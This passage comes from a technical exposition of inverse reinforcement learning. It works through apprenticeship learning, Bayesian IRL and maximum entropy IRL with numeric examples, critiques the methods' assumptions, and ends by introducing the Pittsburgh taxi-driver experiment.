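Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). If a cat starts in the bedroom and there is one feature for each room, its feature expectations are 1 for the bedroom, 0.9 for the hall and 8.1 for the kitchen. These are the same numbers that multiply B, H and K in V(bedroom) above.

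Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are at most a distance ε apart, their values differ by at most ε, since the difference in value is w multiplied by the difference in feature expectations and the length of w is at most 1. So the learner can ignore the question of what the weights are and look for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the teacher's. The algorithm runs as follows:

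1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Suppose the learner's first policy is to stay in the bedroom, with feature expectations of 10 for the bedroom, 0 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen. The cat's differ from these by −9, 0.9 and 8.1, and scaling these differences to length 1 gives weights of about −0.74, 0.07 and 0.67. The best policy for these weights is to go straight to the kitchen. It matches the cat exactly, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

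The learner now does as well as the cat under every possible reward, even if the cat hates the hall and the learner gives the hall a positive weight. The mistake would matter if the flat changed. Suppose the owner opens a longer route to the kitchen through two rooms that are worth nothing to the cat. With a reward of −2 for the hall, the detour is worth 7.29 to the cat and the hall route 6.3, so the cat takes the detour. A learner that plans with its inferred weights still walks through the hall. The guarantee covers only the task the teacher demonstrated, so a learner that relies on it loses much of the advantage that inferring a reward was supposed to have over copying the behaviour.

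In larger problems the algorithm usually stops with a whole collection of policies, none of which need match the teacher alone. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection is within ε of the teacher's value. A designer can look through them and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature expectations come close to the teacher's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

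k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

They also give a version that replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a simple geometric projection.

### How many trajectories are enough

The observer has to estimate the teacher's feature expectations by averaging over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng show that the learner comes within ε of the teacher's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

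m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For 15 features and a 95 percent probability of keeping the error within 10 percent of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives about 19,200 trajectories. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger map needs no more demonstrations unless it also needs more features.

Abbeel and Ng's proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each feature, which limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. The trajectories must therefore be independent runs of one policy. This is a weaker use of independence than in the Bayesian product. They never calculate how probable an action is under a given reward, and the trajectories affect the result only through their average. More trajectories reduce the sampling noise in that average, so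 an observer who already knew the feature expectations exactly would learn nothing from another demonstration.

This also means the teacher need not be optimal. If she always brakes too late, the average converges to late braking, and the learner drives as well as she does, with the same late braking. Dependence between the trajectories does more harm. If the observer recorded every trip in one wet week, the average would converge to how she drives in the rain, and the formula would give too high an accuracy for her driving in general.

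Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which had a reward. Their method came close to the teacher's performance after a few trajectories. Of three simpler methods that imitated the teacher's actions directly, one needed far more trajectories, and two never came that close because their policies were too crude. The comparison somewhat favours IRL because the true reward was a weighted sum of the features that the learner had.

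In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful to deliberately hitting other cars. The learner had 15 features for the lane and the distance to the nearest car. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection, and each one resembled its demonstration. One trajectory per style was enough, far fewer than the formula requires, because the formula covers the worst case. The inferred weights mostly made sense. For example, the careful style had a penalty for collisions. But the style of staying in the middle lane and ignoring other cars got a small positive weight for collisions, and Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

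### A prior over utilities

Neither method attaches probabilities to the rewards that remain. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, had already done so for a different kind of problem, the decision tree, which branches at every choice and chance event and ends in outcomes. The unknown is a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. In a related paper, *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller had argued for treating a person's utilities as uncertain quantities like any others and estimating their distribution from a database of other people's utilities. That distribution can serve as the prior.

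The method, as described in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), assumes that the decision maker always picks the option with the highest expected utility and that the observer knows the probabilities in the decision tree. Each observed choice therefore implies that the expected utility of the chosen option is at least that of every alternative. The observer rules out utility functions that violate any of these inequalities, and the prior gives the relative probabilities of the rest. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), the observer then samples a utility function from the resulting posterior.

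Suppose a patient values full recovery at 1, death at 0 and partial recovery at an unknown u, with all values of u between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. She chooses an operation with an 80 percent chance of full recovery and a 20 percent chance of death over medication that is certain to give partial recovery, so u is at most 0.8 and the posterior is uniform between 0 and 0.8. If she would refuse the operation with a 60 percent chance of full recovery and a 40 percent chance of death, u must also be at least 0.6, which leaves the range from 0.6 to 0.8.

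The inequalities are no longer linear when the person has later choices that the observer hasn't seen, because a rational person will then choose whatever is best under the unknown utilities. Chajewska and colleagues replaced the exact expected utilities with upper and lower bounds. An observation rules out a utility function only if the chosen option's upper bound is below an alternative's lower bound. This never discards a rational person's true utilities, but it keeps some utility functions that the evidence should have excluded.

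Like the method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, this one uses a prior and a posterior. The main differences are that the 2007 method infers rewards in an MDP, where a tree of all possible futures would be endless, and that it allows for mistakes by the teacher. In Chajewska and colleagues' method, the likelihood of a choice is effectively 1 if the utilities fit it and 0 if they don't, so the product of the likelihoods only shows whether every observation fits. For the commuter of the five mornings, the first street morning would raise the probability of "time" from 50 to 100 percent, and the other four would add nothing. Four street mornings and one park morning would rule out every hypothesis, whereas the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives odds of 20 to 1 for "time".

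Hansen and colleagues note that a rational agent can take two different actions in the same situation only if both have the same expected utility or if its preferences have changed. They designed their methods for agents whose behaviour changes, but these methods need extra rules for deciding which conflicting observations to give up. They used no prior, and chose the utilities at the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the remaining region. This is a reasonable way to stay away from the relaxed boundaries, but it doesn't show how much more probable the centre is than any other point.

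### One wrong turn

Suppose the cat usually goes from the hall to the kitchen but once wanders back to the bedroom. An observer who assumes that both actions are optimal must give the kitchen and the bedroom the same value, so B = 1.9K − 0.9H. The earlier conditions, K ≥ H and B ≤ 0.9K + 0.1H, still apply. All three can hold only if B, H and K are equal, so the observer must conclude that the cat doesn't care where it is, even after seeing hundreds of trips to the kitchen and only one lapse.

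The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for future research. Their penalty for violated conditions can accommodate the lapse, but it doesn't model how often cats lapse, so it can't determine how much evidence one lapse provides against a hundred ordinary trips. Abbeel and Ng's method can learn from an imperfect teacher only by matching her performance, flaws included. Rust's noise terms would explain the lapse as a temporary influence on the cat, but Rust did not calculate a probability for each set of costs that might have produced his records. An observer needs those probabilities to know how much the demonstrations leave undecided.

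## 2007: the Bayesian formulation and its independence assumption

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, two computer scientists at the University of Illinois, published a method that assigns a probability to every candidate reward function. They argued that a typical record of behaviour contains too little information to single out one reward. In their example, a task has four states, and the teacher's best action in one state leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of those three would explain her policy.

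Their method also needs less from the teacher than Ng and Russell's. It can work from a few recorded actions instead of a complete policy, allows for mistakes by the teacher, and can combine records from several teachers in the same calculation.

### Two assumptions about the teacher

The observer knows the MDP except for the reward, and has a list O of pairs (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ), where aᵢ is the action the teacher took in state sᵢ. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend on the state alone, because observers usually have little information about the worth of individual actions. They also restrict every reward to between −Rmax and Rmax.

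Their first assumption about the teacher is that she is trying to collect as much reward as possible, which excludes one who sometimes acts at random in order to explore. Their second is that her policy is stationary. Because it is stationary, they say, the probability of the whole record is a product:

P(O|R) = P((s₁,a₁)|R) · P((s₂,a₂)|R) · … · P((sₙ,aₙ)|R)

Each factor has to mean the probability of the action given the state, since successive states clearly depend on each other.

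### Does a stationary policy make the actions independent?

Suppose a commuter can walk to work along North Street or South Street, which are equally quick and pleasant. Before her first day she tosses a coin to choose a street, and she then takes that street every morning. Her policy never changes and always collects the maximum reward, so she satisfies both assumptions. An observer who knows her reward gives North Street a probability of 50 percent on Monday. But if she takes it on Monday, she is certain to take it on Tuesday, so the two mornings are not independent given the reward.

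This matters when the observer compares rewards. Suppose the only other hypothesis is that she prefers North Street and therefore always takes it. After ten mornings on North Street, the record has a probability of 1 under this hypothesis and 1/2 under indifference, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of a preference. An observer who multiplies ten probabilities of 1/2 instead gets odds of 1,024 to 1, because this counts each of the last nine mornings as new evidence even though they added no information about her reward.

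A stationary policy makes the actions independent given the policy and the states. An observer who knows only the reward must average over the policies that the teacher might have adopted:

P(a₁,…,aₙ|s₁,…,sₙ,R) = Σ_π P(π|R) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₙ|sₙ)

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this formula in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). If the reward allows only one policy, the sum has a single term and the product is correct. If it allows several policies, the average of the products generally differs from the product of the averages, as it does for the two streets.

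The Boltzmann rule solves this problem because the reward and β together determine the probability of every action in every state. Under that rule, the commuter would toss a new coin each morning. Ramachandran and Amir's product is therefore correct for their model because of this choice rule, which they add next, rather than because of stationarity. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bajgar, Abate and colleagues assume that the actions are independent given the Q-values, without arguing from stationarity.

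The observer also has to know β. Ramachandran and Amir note in a footnote that the probabilities should also depend on β, but they treat it as a fixed parameter for simplicity. Suppose a commuter's reward makes the street worth 1 more than the park, and her β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. She takes the street on 62 percent of mornings if β is 0.5 and 95 percent if it is 3, or 79 percent on average. Raising the average to the fifth power gives a 30 percent probability of five street mornings in a row. The correct probability is 44 percent, because each street morning makes the higher β more probable, and therefore the next street morning too. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give β its own prior and infer it together with the reward. The actions are then independent given both the reward and β, but not given the reward alone.

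Ramachandran and Amir's own example of a suitable teacher is a program that learned its policy by reinforcement learning. Two such programs can have the same reward and end up with different policies, perhaps because one of them happened to discover a shortcut. Every action in a program's record then reflects the luck of the same training run, which is a shared hidden cause. (Researchers later built models in which the reward leaves the policy open.)

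The product doesn't require a stationary policy either. If a commuter chooses more reliably each week and the observer knows by how much, her policy changes over time, but the observer can still multiply the probabilities of her choices, using a different β for each week.

### A constant that depends on the reward

For the individual factors, Ramachandran and Amir use an exponential in Q*, as in the Boltzmann rule, but write the denominator simply as Z_i:

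P((s_i,a_i)|R) = (1/Z_i) · exp(β · Q*(s_i,a_i))

Multiplying the factors together and applying Bayes' theorem gives their posterior:

P(R|O) = (1/Z′) · exp(β · Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i)) · P(R)

They note that Z′ is hard to compute, but say this doesn't matter because their algorithm needs only the ratio of the probabilities of two rewards, and Z′ cancels from the ratio. However, Z′ cancels only if it is the same for both rewards. The probability of the data, P(O), is the same for both, but Z′ also contains every Z_i. For the probabilities of the actions in a state to add up to 1, Z_i must be the sum of exp(β · Q*(s_i,b)) over all actions b, and this sum changes with R.

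Readers have interpreted the formula both ways. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the likelihood with the sum over actions and attribute it to Ramachandran and Amir, as do Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis reproduce it without the sum and call the exponential term an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. Ramachandran and Amir don't say which version their program used, but they leave the constant out when they prove how fast their algorithm works.

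Adding the same constant c to every reward changes the likelihood only in the version without the sum over actions. The teacher collects an extra c at every step whatever she does, so every Q* rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). Without the sum, this multiplies the likelihood of n observations by exp(nβc/(1 − γ)). For five observations with c = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. With the sum, the numerator and denominator of each factor grow by the same proportion, so the likelihood stays the same. It should, because the constant doesn't make any action better compared with the others.

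Suppose the observer sees the cat in the three-room flat go once from the hall to the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 1 and the other rooms nothing, the Q* of this move is 9. If every room is worth 1, it is 10. Without the sum, and with β = 1, a cat that is indifferent between the rooms therefore fits the evidence e times better than one that likes the kitchen. With the sum, the move has a probability of 85 percent for the cat that likes the kitchen and 50 percent for the indifferent one, so the evidence favours the kitchen. Without the sum and with a uniform prior, no reward is more probable than Rmax in every state, whatever the teacher did, because raising the reward of a state never lowers any Q*.

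Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, study the same mistake when a robot learns from whole trajectories, where the sum runs over all the trajectories a person might have shown. In their simplest example, a robot must work out whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically, and the person holds it horizontally. That angle scores −5 under the "horizontal" reward, the best score any angle can get under that reward, and about −1.57 under the "vertical" reward, the worst score any angle can get under that one. A robot that compares only these two numbers concludes that the person wants the cup vertical.

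Hoegerman and Losey show that leaving out the sum is harmless if it is the same for every reward, but it rarely is in practice. They simulated 100 people in each of three tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), with three demonstrations per person. The robots that ignored the sum made the largest errors in all three. Hoegerman and Losey cite other papers for leaving out the sum, not Ramachandran and Amir's.

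Even with the sum added, the rule may not describe real teachers. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, find the complete Boltzmann rule awkward and hard to justify, and prefer a prior on how far the teacher's policy falls short of the best one. A poor choice of β can also make the method's estimates wrong. Brown and Niekum simulated teachers on a 9-by-9 grid who took a random action 20 percent of the time, and used Bayesian IRL to estimate an upper limit on how much reward a learner would lose. With β between 1 and 10, the limits were mostly correct. With β = 50, they were often too low, because the method treated the teachers' random actions as deliberate.

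### Priors on the rewards

Most of Ramachandran and Amir's priors treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is separate from the assumption that the demonstrations are independent, and an observer can make either one without the other. The rewards are independent only before the observer sees any data. After seeing the cat leave the bedroom for the hall, the observer can believe that the bedroom has a high reward only if they also believe that one of the other rooms does.

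For an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax. It suggests that an observer who doesn't want to choose a limit can try giving every reward function the same weight, however large its values. This second option doesn't produce a usable posterior, because adding a constant to all the rewards leaves the correct likelihood unchanged. The total weight is therefore infinite, and the observer can't scale it to add up to 1.

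If most states have a reward close to zero, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). It has a sharp peak at zero, so the most probable reward function often assigns exactly zero reward to many states.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests a Beta distribution for planning problems, where a few goal states have a high reward and most other states a low one. Its formula favours extreme values, but it is symmetrical. About 20 percent of states fall in the top tenth of the reward range and 20 percent in the bottom tenth, so goals would be as common as ordinary states. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would fit the description better.

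The last prior, which they borrow from the Ising model of magnetism in physics, drops the independence between states. They tried it on adventure games in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure. A state consists of the player's position and a number of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states that differ in only one fact are neighbours, and they probably have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters to a player who already has the treasure. The prior is

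P(R) ∝ exp(−J · Σ R(s)R(s′) − H · Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. J determines how strongly neighbouring rewards are linked (in this formula it must be negative if neighbours are to be alike) and H shifts all the rewards up or down. In the experiments, this prior gave more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian ones. The likelihood was the same product as before, so the improvement came entirely from what the observer assumed about dungeons.

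### The most probable reward

Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 2 connects their method with Ng and Russell's linear program. They say that if the observer knows the teacher's whole policy and the policy is optimal, the program's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They omitted this proof and some others for lack of space.

Part of the connection is easy to see. The logarithm of the Laplace density is a constant minus |r|/2σ, so finding the most probable reward means subtracting a penalty on the absolute rewards, just as Ng and Russell do. After division by β, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

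Σ_s Q*(s,a₁) − λ · Σ_s |R(s)|, with λ = 1/(2βσ)

But the first term differs from Ng and Russell's, which adds up the margins by which the teacher's action beats the next best one. The formula doesn't include the next best action. For the cat, with rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.5, Ng and Russell's program assigns a reward of 1 to the kitchen and −1 to each of the other rooms, while the formula assigns 1 to all three. Dividing by the sum over actions doesn't fix this, because a larger margin hardly increases a probability that is already close to 1. The theorem would hold for a likelihood that grew exponentially with the margin and was zero for every reward under which the teacher's policy is not optimal.

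Choi and Kim later rewrote several IRL methods as searches for the most probable reward, with a different likelihood for each. For Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm, they used a uniform prior and a likelihood that depends on how far the teacher's results fall short of the best possible ones. The Bayesian formulation can therefore reproduce these older methods, but usually only with a likelihood other than the Boltzmann one.

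### Acting on the average reward

A learner with a posterior over rewards still has to decide what to do. By Theorem 3, it can average the rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and act optimally for the average. This is much simpler than computing the best policy for each reward and trying to find a compromise.

The proof uses Ng and Russell's formula for the values of a fixed policy, V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where P_π contains the transition probabilities under policy π. These values are a weighted sum of the rewards, so a policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior's average reward. The policy that is best for the average reward therefore has the highest average value in every state. The highest value achievable under the true reward doesn't depend on which policy the learner chooses, so this policy also has the smallest average loss.

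Suppose the cat's owner has opened the longer route to the kitchen, and the learner thinks the hall is equally likely to be worth 0 or −2 to the cat. The route through the hall is worth 8.1 if the hall is worth 0 and 6.3 if it is worth −2, while the detour is worth 7.29 either way. At the average hall reward of −1, the hall route is worth 7.2, halfway between 8.1 and 6.3, so the learner takes the detour. This loses 0.81 if the hall is harmless but avoids a loss of 0.99 if the hall is worth −2.

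Ramachandran and Amir claim this result for a whole family of ways to combine the losses in different states, but their proof covers only the sum of the losses. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and in one state the learner will lose nothing under the first reward and 10 under the second. In another state, it can choose between an action that loses 3 under the first reward and one that loses 4 under the second. The policy for the average reward takes the first action, because its average loss is 1.5 instead of 2. But if only the worst state counts, the second action is better, because its average loss is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 instead of (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5.

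Choi and Kim object that the average reward can produce a policy that contradicts the demonstrations. In their example, five states form a chain. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the second returns to the left end. The reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere, so the teacher always takes the first action, and the observer sees her do so in every state. Yet the best policy for the average reward takes the second action at the left end, and with a uniform prior it also does so in the next state. The most probable reward gives the teacher's policy in both cases.

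This is consistent with Theorem 3, which guarantees the smallest average loss but not agreement with the teacher. A policy that is optimal under several rewards is also optimal under any average of them, because the rewards that make it optimal are defined by a set of linear inequalities. The teacher's actions can be suboptimal under the average reward only because the Boltzmann rule gives some probability to rewards under which she made mistakes. An observer who is sure that she made none could remove the conflict by setting β very large.

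Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on grids of 576 and 1,024 squares. With the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward led to better policies than the sampled average in all four comparisons. With a uniform prior, it led to better policies in three of four, but the sampled average was closer to the true reward weights in all four.

### PolicyWalk

The posterior average of the reward function has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program moves at random among the possible reward functions so that, in the long run, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the reward functions it visits then serves as the estimate.

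They restrict the rewards to a grid with a spacing of δ. Each step of the walk requires the optimal Q-values for a new reward, and computing these from scratch would be expensive. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves work by remembering the current optimal policy:

1. Pick a random reward function R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function R̃ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R̃, which is quick because they are weighted sums of the rewards.
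4. If some action now beats the one that π prescribes, update the policy, starting from π.
5. Move to R̃ if its posterior probability is higher than R's. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay at R.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the observer has seen the cat go once from the bedroom to the hall, has a uniform prior, and sets β = 1 and δ = 0.1. The walk is at a reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the other rooms, and PolicyWalk proposes raising the bedroom's reward to 0.1. Heading for the kitchen is still the best policy, but the probability of the observed move falls from 69.2 to 67.3 percent, so PolicyWalk accepts the proposal with probability 0.97. If the walk later reaches 0.9 for the bedroom and PolicyWalk proposes 1, staying in the bedroom becomes the better choice and PolicyWalk has to update the policy. The probability of the observed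 move falls from 50 to 29 percent, so PolicyWalk accepts with probability 0.58. Without the sum over actions, it would always accept both proposals, because each raises the Q* of the observed move, and the walk would drift towards a high reward for the room the cat left.

Even with this shortcut, the program may have to solve planning problems thousands of times. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, report a modified algorithm that converges much faster.

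### How long the walk takes

A random walk is useful only if its starting point stops affecting its samples within a reasonable time. According to Theorem 4, PolicyWalk can sample the posterior to within an error of ε in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps if there are N states, the prior is uniform, and Rmax is O(1/N).

The proof relies on a result by David Applegate and Ravi Kannan that such walks are fast when the logarithm of the probability is close to concave, so it has no deep valleys between separate peaks. The logarithm of Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood is β times a sum of Q-values. For a fixed policy, this sum is a linear function of the rewards, so it has no valleys. The sum of the optimal Q-values stays within 2N·Rmax/(1 − γ) of that linear function, so small rewards keep the valleys shallow. The proof leaves out the sum over actions, but the same argument works with it included and a larger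 constant.

The bound contains the factor exp(4βN·Rmax/(1 − γ)). With β = 1, γ = 0.9, 100 states and rewards of up to 1, this factor is e⁴⁰⁰⁰. If Rmax is 1/N, the factor no longer grows with the number of states, but it is still e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. A real walk may settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The proof also assumes at most N observations, so a longer record requires even smaller rewards.

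Ramachandran and Amir say that the limit on Rmax is not really a restriction, because the observer can multiply the rewards by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards while keeping β the same changes the model of the teacher. If the street's advantage to a commuter shrinks from 1 to 0.01, she takes it on 50.25 percent of mornings instead of 73.1 percent, and five mornings on the street give odds of 1.05 to 1 instead of 148 to 1. Raising β a hundredfold would restore the original odds, but also the original, enormous factor.

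In exploratory tests, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that the result depended mostly on where the walk started, which indicates that the walk had not converged. The result was consistently better than the starting reward, but only slightly.

### The experiments

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards independently from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of teacher. The first learned by Q-learning, updating a table of estimated Q-values after each step, but they kept it just short of the optimal policy. The second maximised its reward over slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required.

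They ran PolicyWalk with a uniform prior and compared it with Ng and Russell's algorithm. The rewards PolicyWalk inferred were substantially closer to the true ones, and the policies based on them lost less reward. For a task with 16 states, they collected the randomly generated rewards that led the teacher to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them next to samples from the posterior. The two sets looked very similar, although the plot showed the rewards of only two states.

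Both teachers in these experiments were simulated, and neither followed the Boltzmann rule. The teacher with limited foresight makes the same mistake every time it returns to a state, for example by missing a reward just beyond its horizon. Except when actions tie, its reward determines its policy, so its actions are independent given the reward, and only the individual factors in the likelihood are wrong. The Q-learning teacher's policy also depends on what happened during its training, so its actions are not independent given the reward, and the product itself is wrong. Bayesian IRL beat the older algorithm with both teachers, which suggests that it can tolerate some misspecification. But Ramachandran and Amir did not include a teacher that followed the rule, so their results don't show how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

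Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used teachers who followed the Boltzmann rule in random MDPs and mazes, and averaged their results over 100 runs. Their implementation of the 2007 method generally failed to find policies better than the teacher's, which they attributed to its restrictive prior. The acceptance rule they give for this method also omits the sum over actions, which may have contributed. Their own sampler, which includes the sum and infers β along with the reward, consistently found policies better than the teacher's.

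## 2008 to 2011: probabilities for whole paths instead of single actions

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood has one factor for each action the teacher takes. A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) instead gave a probability to each complete path. They wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes. They started from Abbeel and Ng's result that a learner whose average features match the teacher's does as well as the teacher under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

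### The least committed distribution

Suppose a commuter can reach her office by three routes. An avenue leads straight there and has no traffic lights. The other two routes cross a bridge to a square, then follow either a lane with one light or a lane with two. An observer finds that she passes half a light per trip on average. She might take the avenue and the one-light lane equally often, or the avenue three quarters of the time and the two-light lane the rest. Many other patterns would also give this average.

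Ziebart and colleagues choose among the distributions with the right averages by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ P log P, measures how uncertain the outcome is. Of these distributions, the one with the highest entropy makes some paths more likely than others only as far as the averages require.

Let ζ stand for a path, f(ζ) for its feature totals and f̃ for the teacher's average. To maximise the entropy under these constraints, one adds a multiplier θ for each feature average and a multiplier κ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1:

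−Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + κ · (Σ_ζ P(ζ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero, so log P(ζ) equals θ · f(ζ) plus a constant. Therefore

P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ_ζ′ exp(θ · f(ζ′))

Ziebart and colleagues interpret the multipliers θ as the teacher's reward weights. The total reward of a path is then θ · f(ζ), and the formula is a Boltzmann rule for whole paths with β = 1. For the commuter, the solution is a weight of −0.83 per traffic light, so she takes the avenue on 61.6 percent of mornings, the one-light lane on 26.8 percent and the two-light lane on 11.6 percent. The entropy of this distribution is 0.90, compared with 0.69 and 0.56 for the two patterns above.

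### Maximum likelihood over independent paths

An observer who has never heard of entropy can arrive at the same weights. Suppose the observer assumes the exponential formula from the start, treats m recorded paths as independent given θ, and multiplies their probabilities. The logarithm of the product is

log P(D|θ) = Σ_i θ · f(ζᵢ) − m · log Z(θ)

The slope of the log-likelihood is m times the difference between the teacher's average features and the model's. It is zero when the two match, so the weights that make the record most probable are the maximum entropy weights. When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of this function is also a global maximum, so a program can find the best weights by following the slope uphill. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the action-level likelihood lacks this guarantee.

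The fitted weights depend on the record only through its averages. If the observer copies every trip ten times, the averages and weights stay the same, but the log-likelihood is ten times as large. Dependence between trips therefore matters most to an observer who wants a posterior. If a commuter repeats her route out of habit, multiplying the probabilities of her trips as if they were independent makes the posterior too narrow, even when the best estimate is right. Ziebart and colleagues reported only the best estimate. They also considered sampling error in the averages, and cited a result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire that allowing for it adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, as a Laplace prior does.

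### A road that branches and a road that doesn't

Suppose that the commuter doesn't mind traffic lights and all three routes are equally good. Under the path-level rule, each route has a probability of one third. Under the action-level rule, she first chooses at home between the avenue and the bridge. The best route over the bridge is as good as the avenue, so each option has a probability of one half. At the square, she is equally likely to take either lane, so each bridge route has a probability of one quarter. Ziebart and colleagues use a network of this shape to explain their objection to the action-level rule. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) had also used that rule.

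The action-level rule can even make the worst route the most probable. The table gives the probabilities with β = 1, first when all routes are worth the same and then when each lane is worth 0.5 more than the avenue.

| Rewards | Rule | Avenue | First lane | Second lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Action-level | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| All equal | Path-level | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Lanes worth 0.5 more | Action-level | 37.8% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
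| Lanes worth 0.5 more | Path-level | 23.3% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

Researchers who build models for labelling sequences, such as the words of a sentence, call this effect label bias. At each junction, a path competes only with the paths that are still open, so a path through many junctions loses probability at every one. The probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. On the way home, the commuter chooses among all three roads at the office door, so the action-level rule gives each a third.

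This difference affects the inferred reward. Suppose the commuter takes each route on a third of mornings. An observer who uses the action-level rule sees her cross the bridge twice as often as she takes the avenue, and wrongly concludes that each lane is worth 0.69 more than the avenue. If she instead tosses a coin at every junction, she takes the avenue half the time, and an observer who uses the path-level rule wrongly concludes that the avenue is worth 0.69 more than either lane. In both cases, observing more mornings makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

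So the path-level rule is better only if people choose between whole routes. It also has the red bus and blue bus problem, because it is Luce's rule with routes as the options. It still predicts that the commuter will cross the bridge on two thirds of mornings, even if the two lanes are just the two sides of a traffic island.

Loops cause a related difficulty. Suppose that at one corner the commuter could circle either of two blocks and come back, with a reward of −0.5 per circuit. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n circuits, each with weight exp(−0.5n), so their combined weight is about 1.21ⁿ. This grows without limit as n increases, so Z(θ) is infinite even though every circuit lowers her total reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z(θ) can fail to converge in this way.

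### The same product with softer values

Listing every path through a city is impossible, so Ziebart and colleagues compute Z by working backwards from the destination. In the commuter's network with all rewards set to zero, the office has a total of 1. The square has a total of 2, one for each lane, and home has 1 + 2 = 3. The probability of crossing the bridge is the square's share of the total at home, or 2/3, and the probability of taking each lane after that is 1/2. Each path across the bridge therefore has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as expected for three paths with equal rewards.

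The path-level model is therefore also a product of action probabilities, and each action depends only on the present state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's. The two models differ in the value they assign to arriving at the square. Ramachandran and Amir's model uses Q*, so this is the value of the best lane, which is 0. In the path-level model it is log 2, or about 0.69, because both lanes contribute to it.

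Rust's model of Harold Zurcher has the same logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but Rust derived it from influences that Zurcher could see and the observer couldn't. Ziebart and colleagues derived it without assuming that the commuter sees anything hidden from the observer.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. The records covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, which made this the largest IRL problem they knew of. The states were the over 300,000 road segments on their map, and the actions were the 900,000 possible moves between segments. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded about 30 percent for being too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained the models on 20 percent of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 80 percent, or 7,403 trips.

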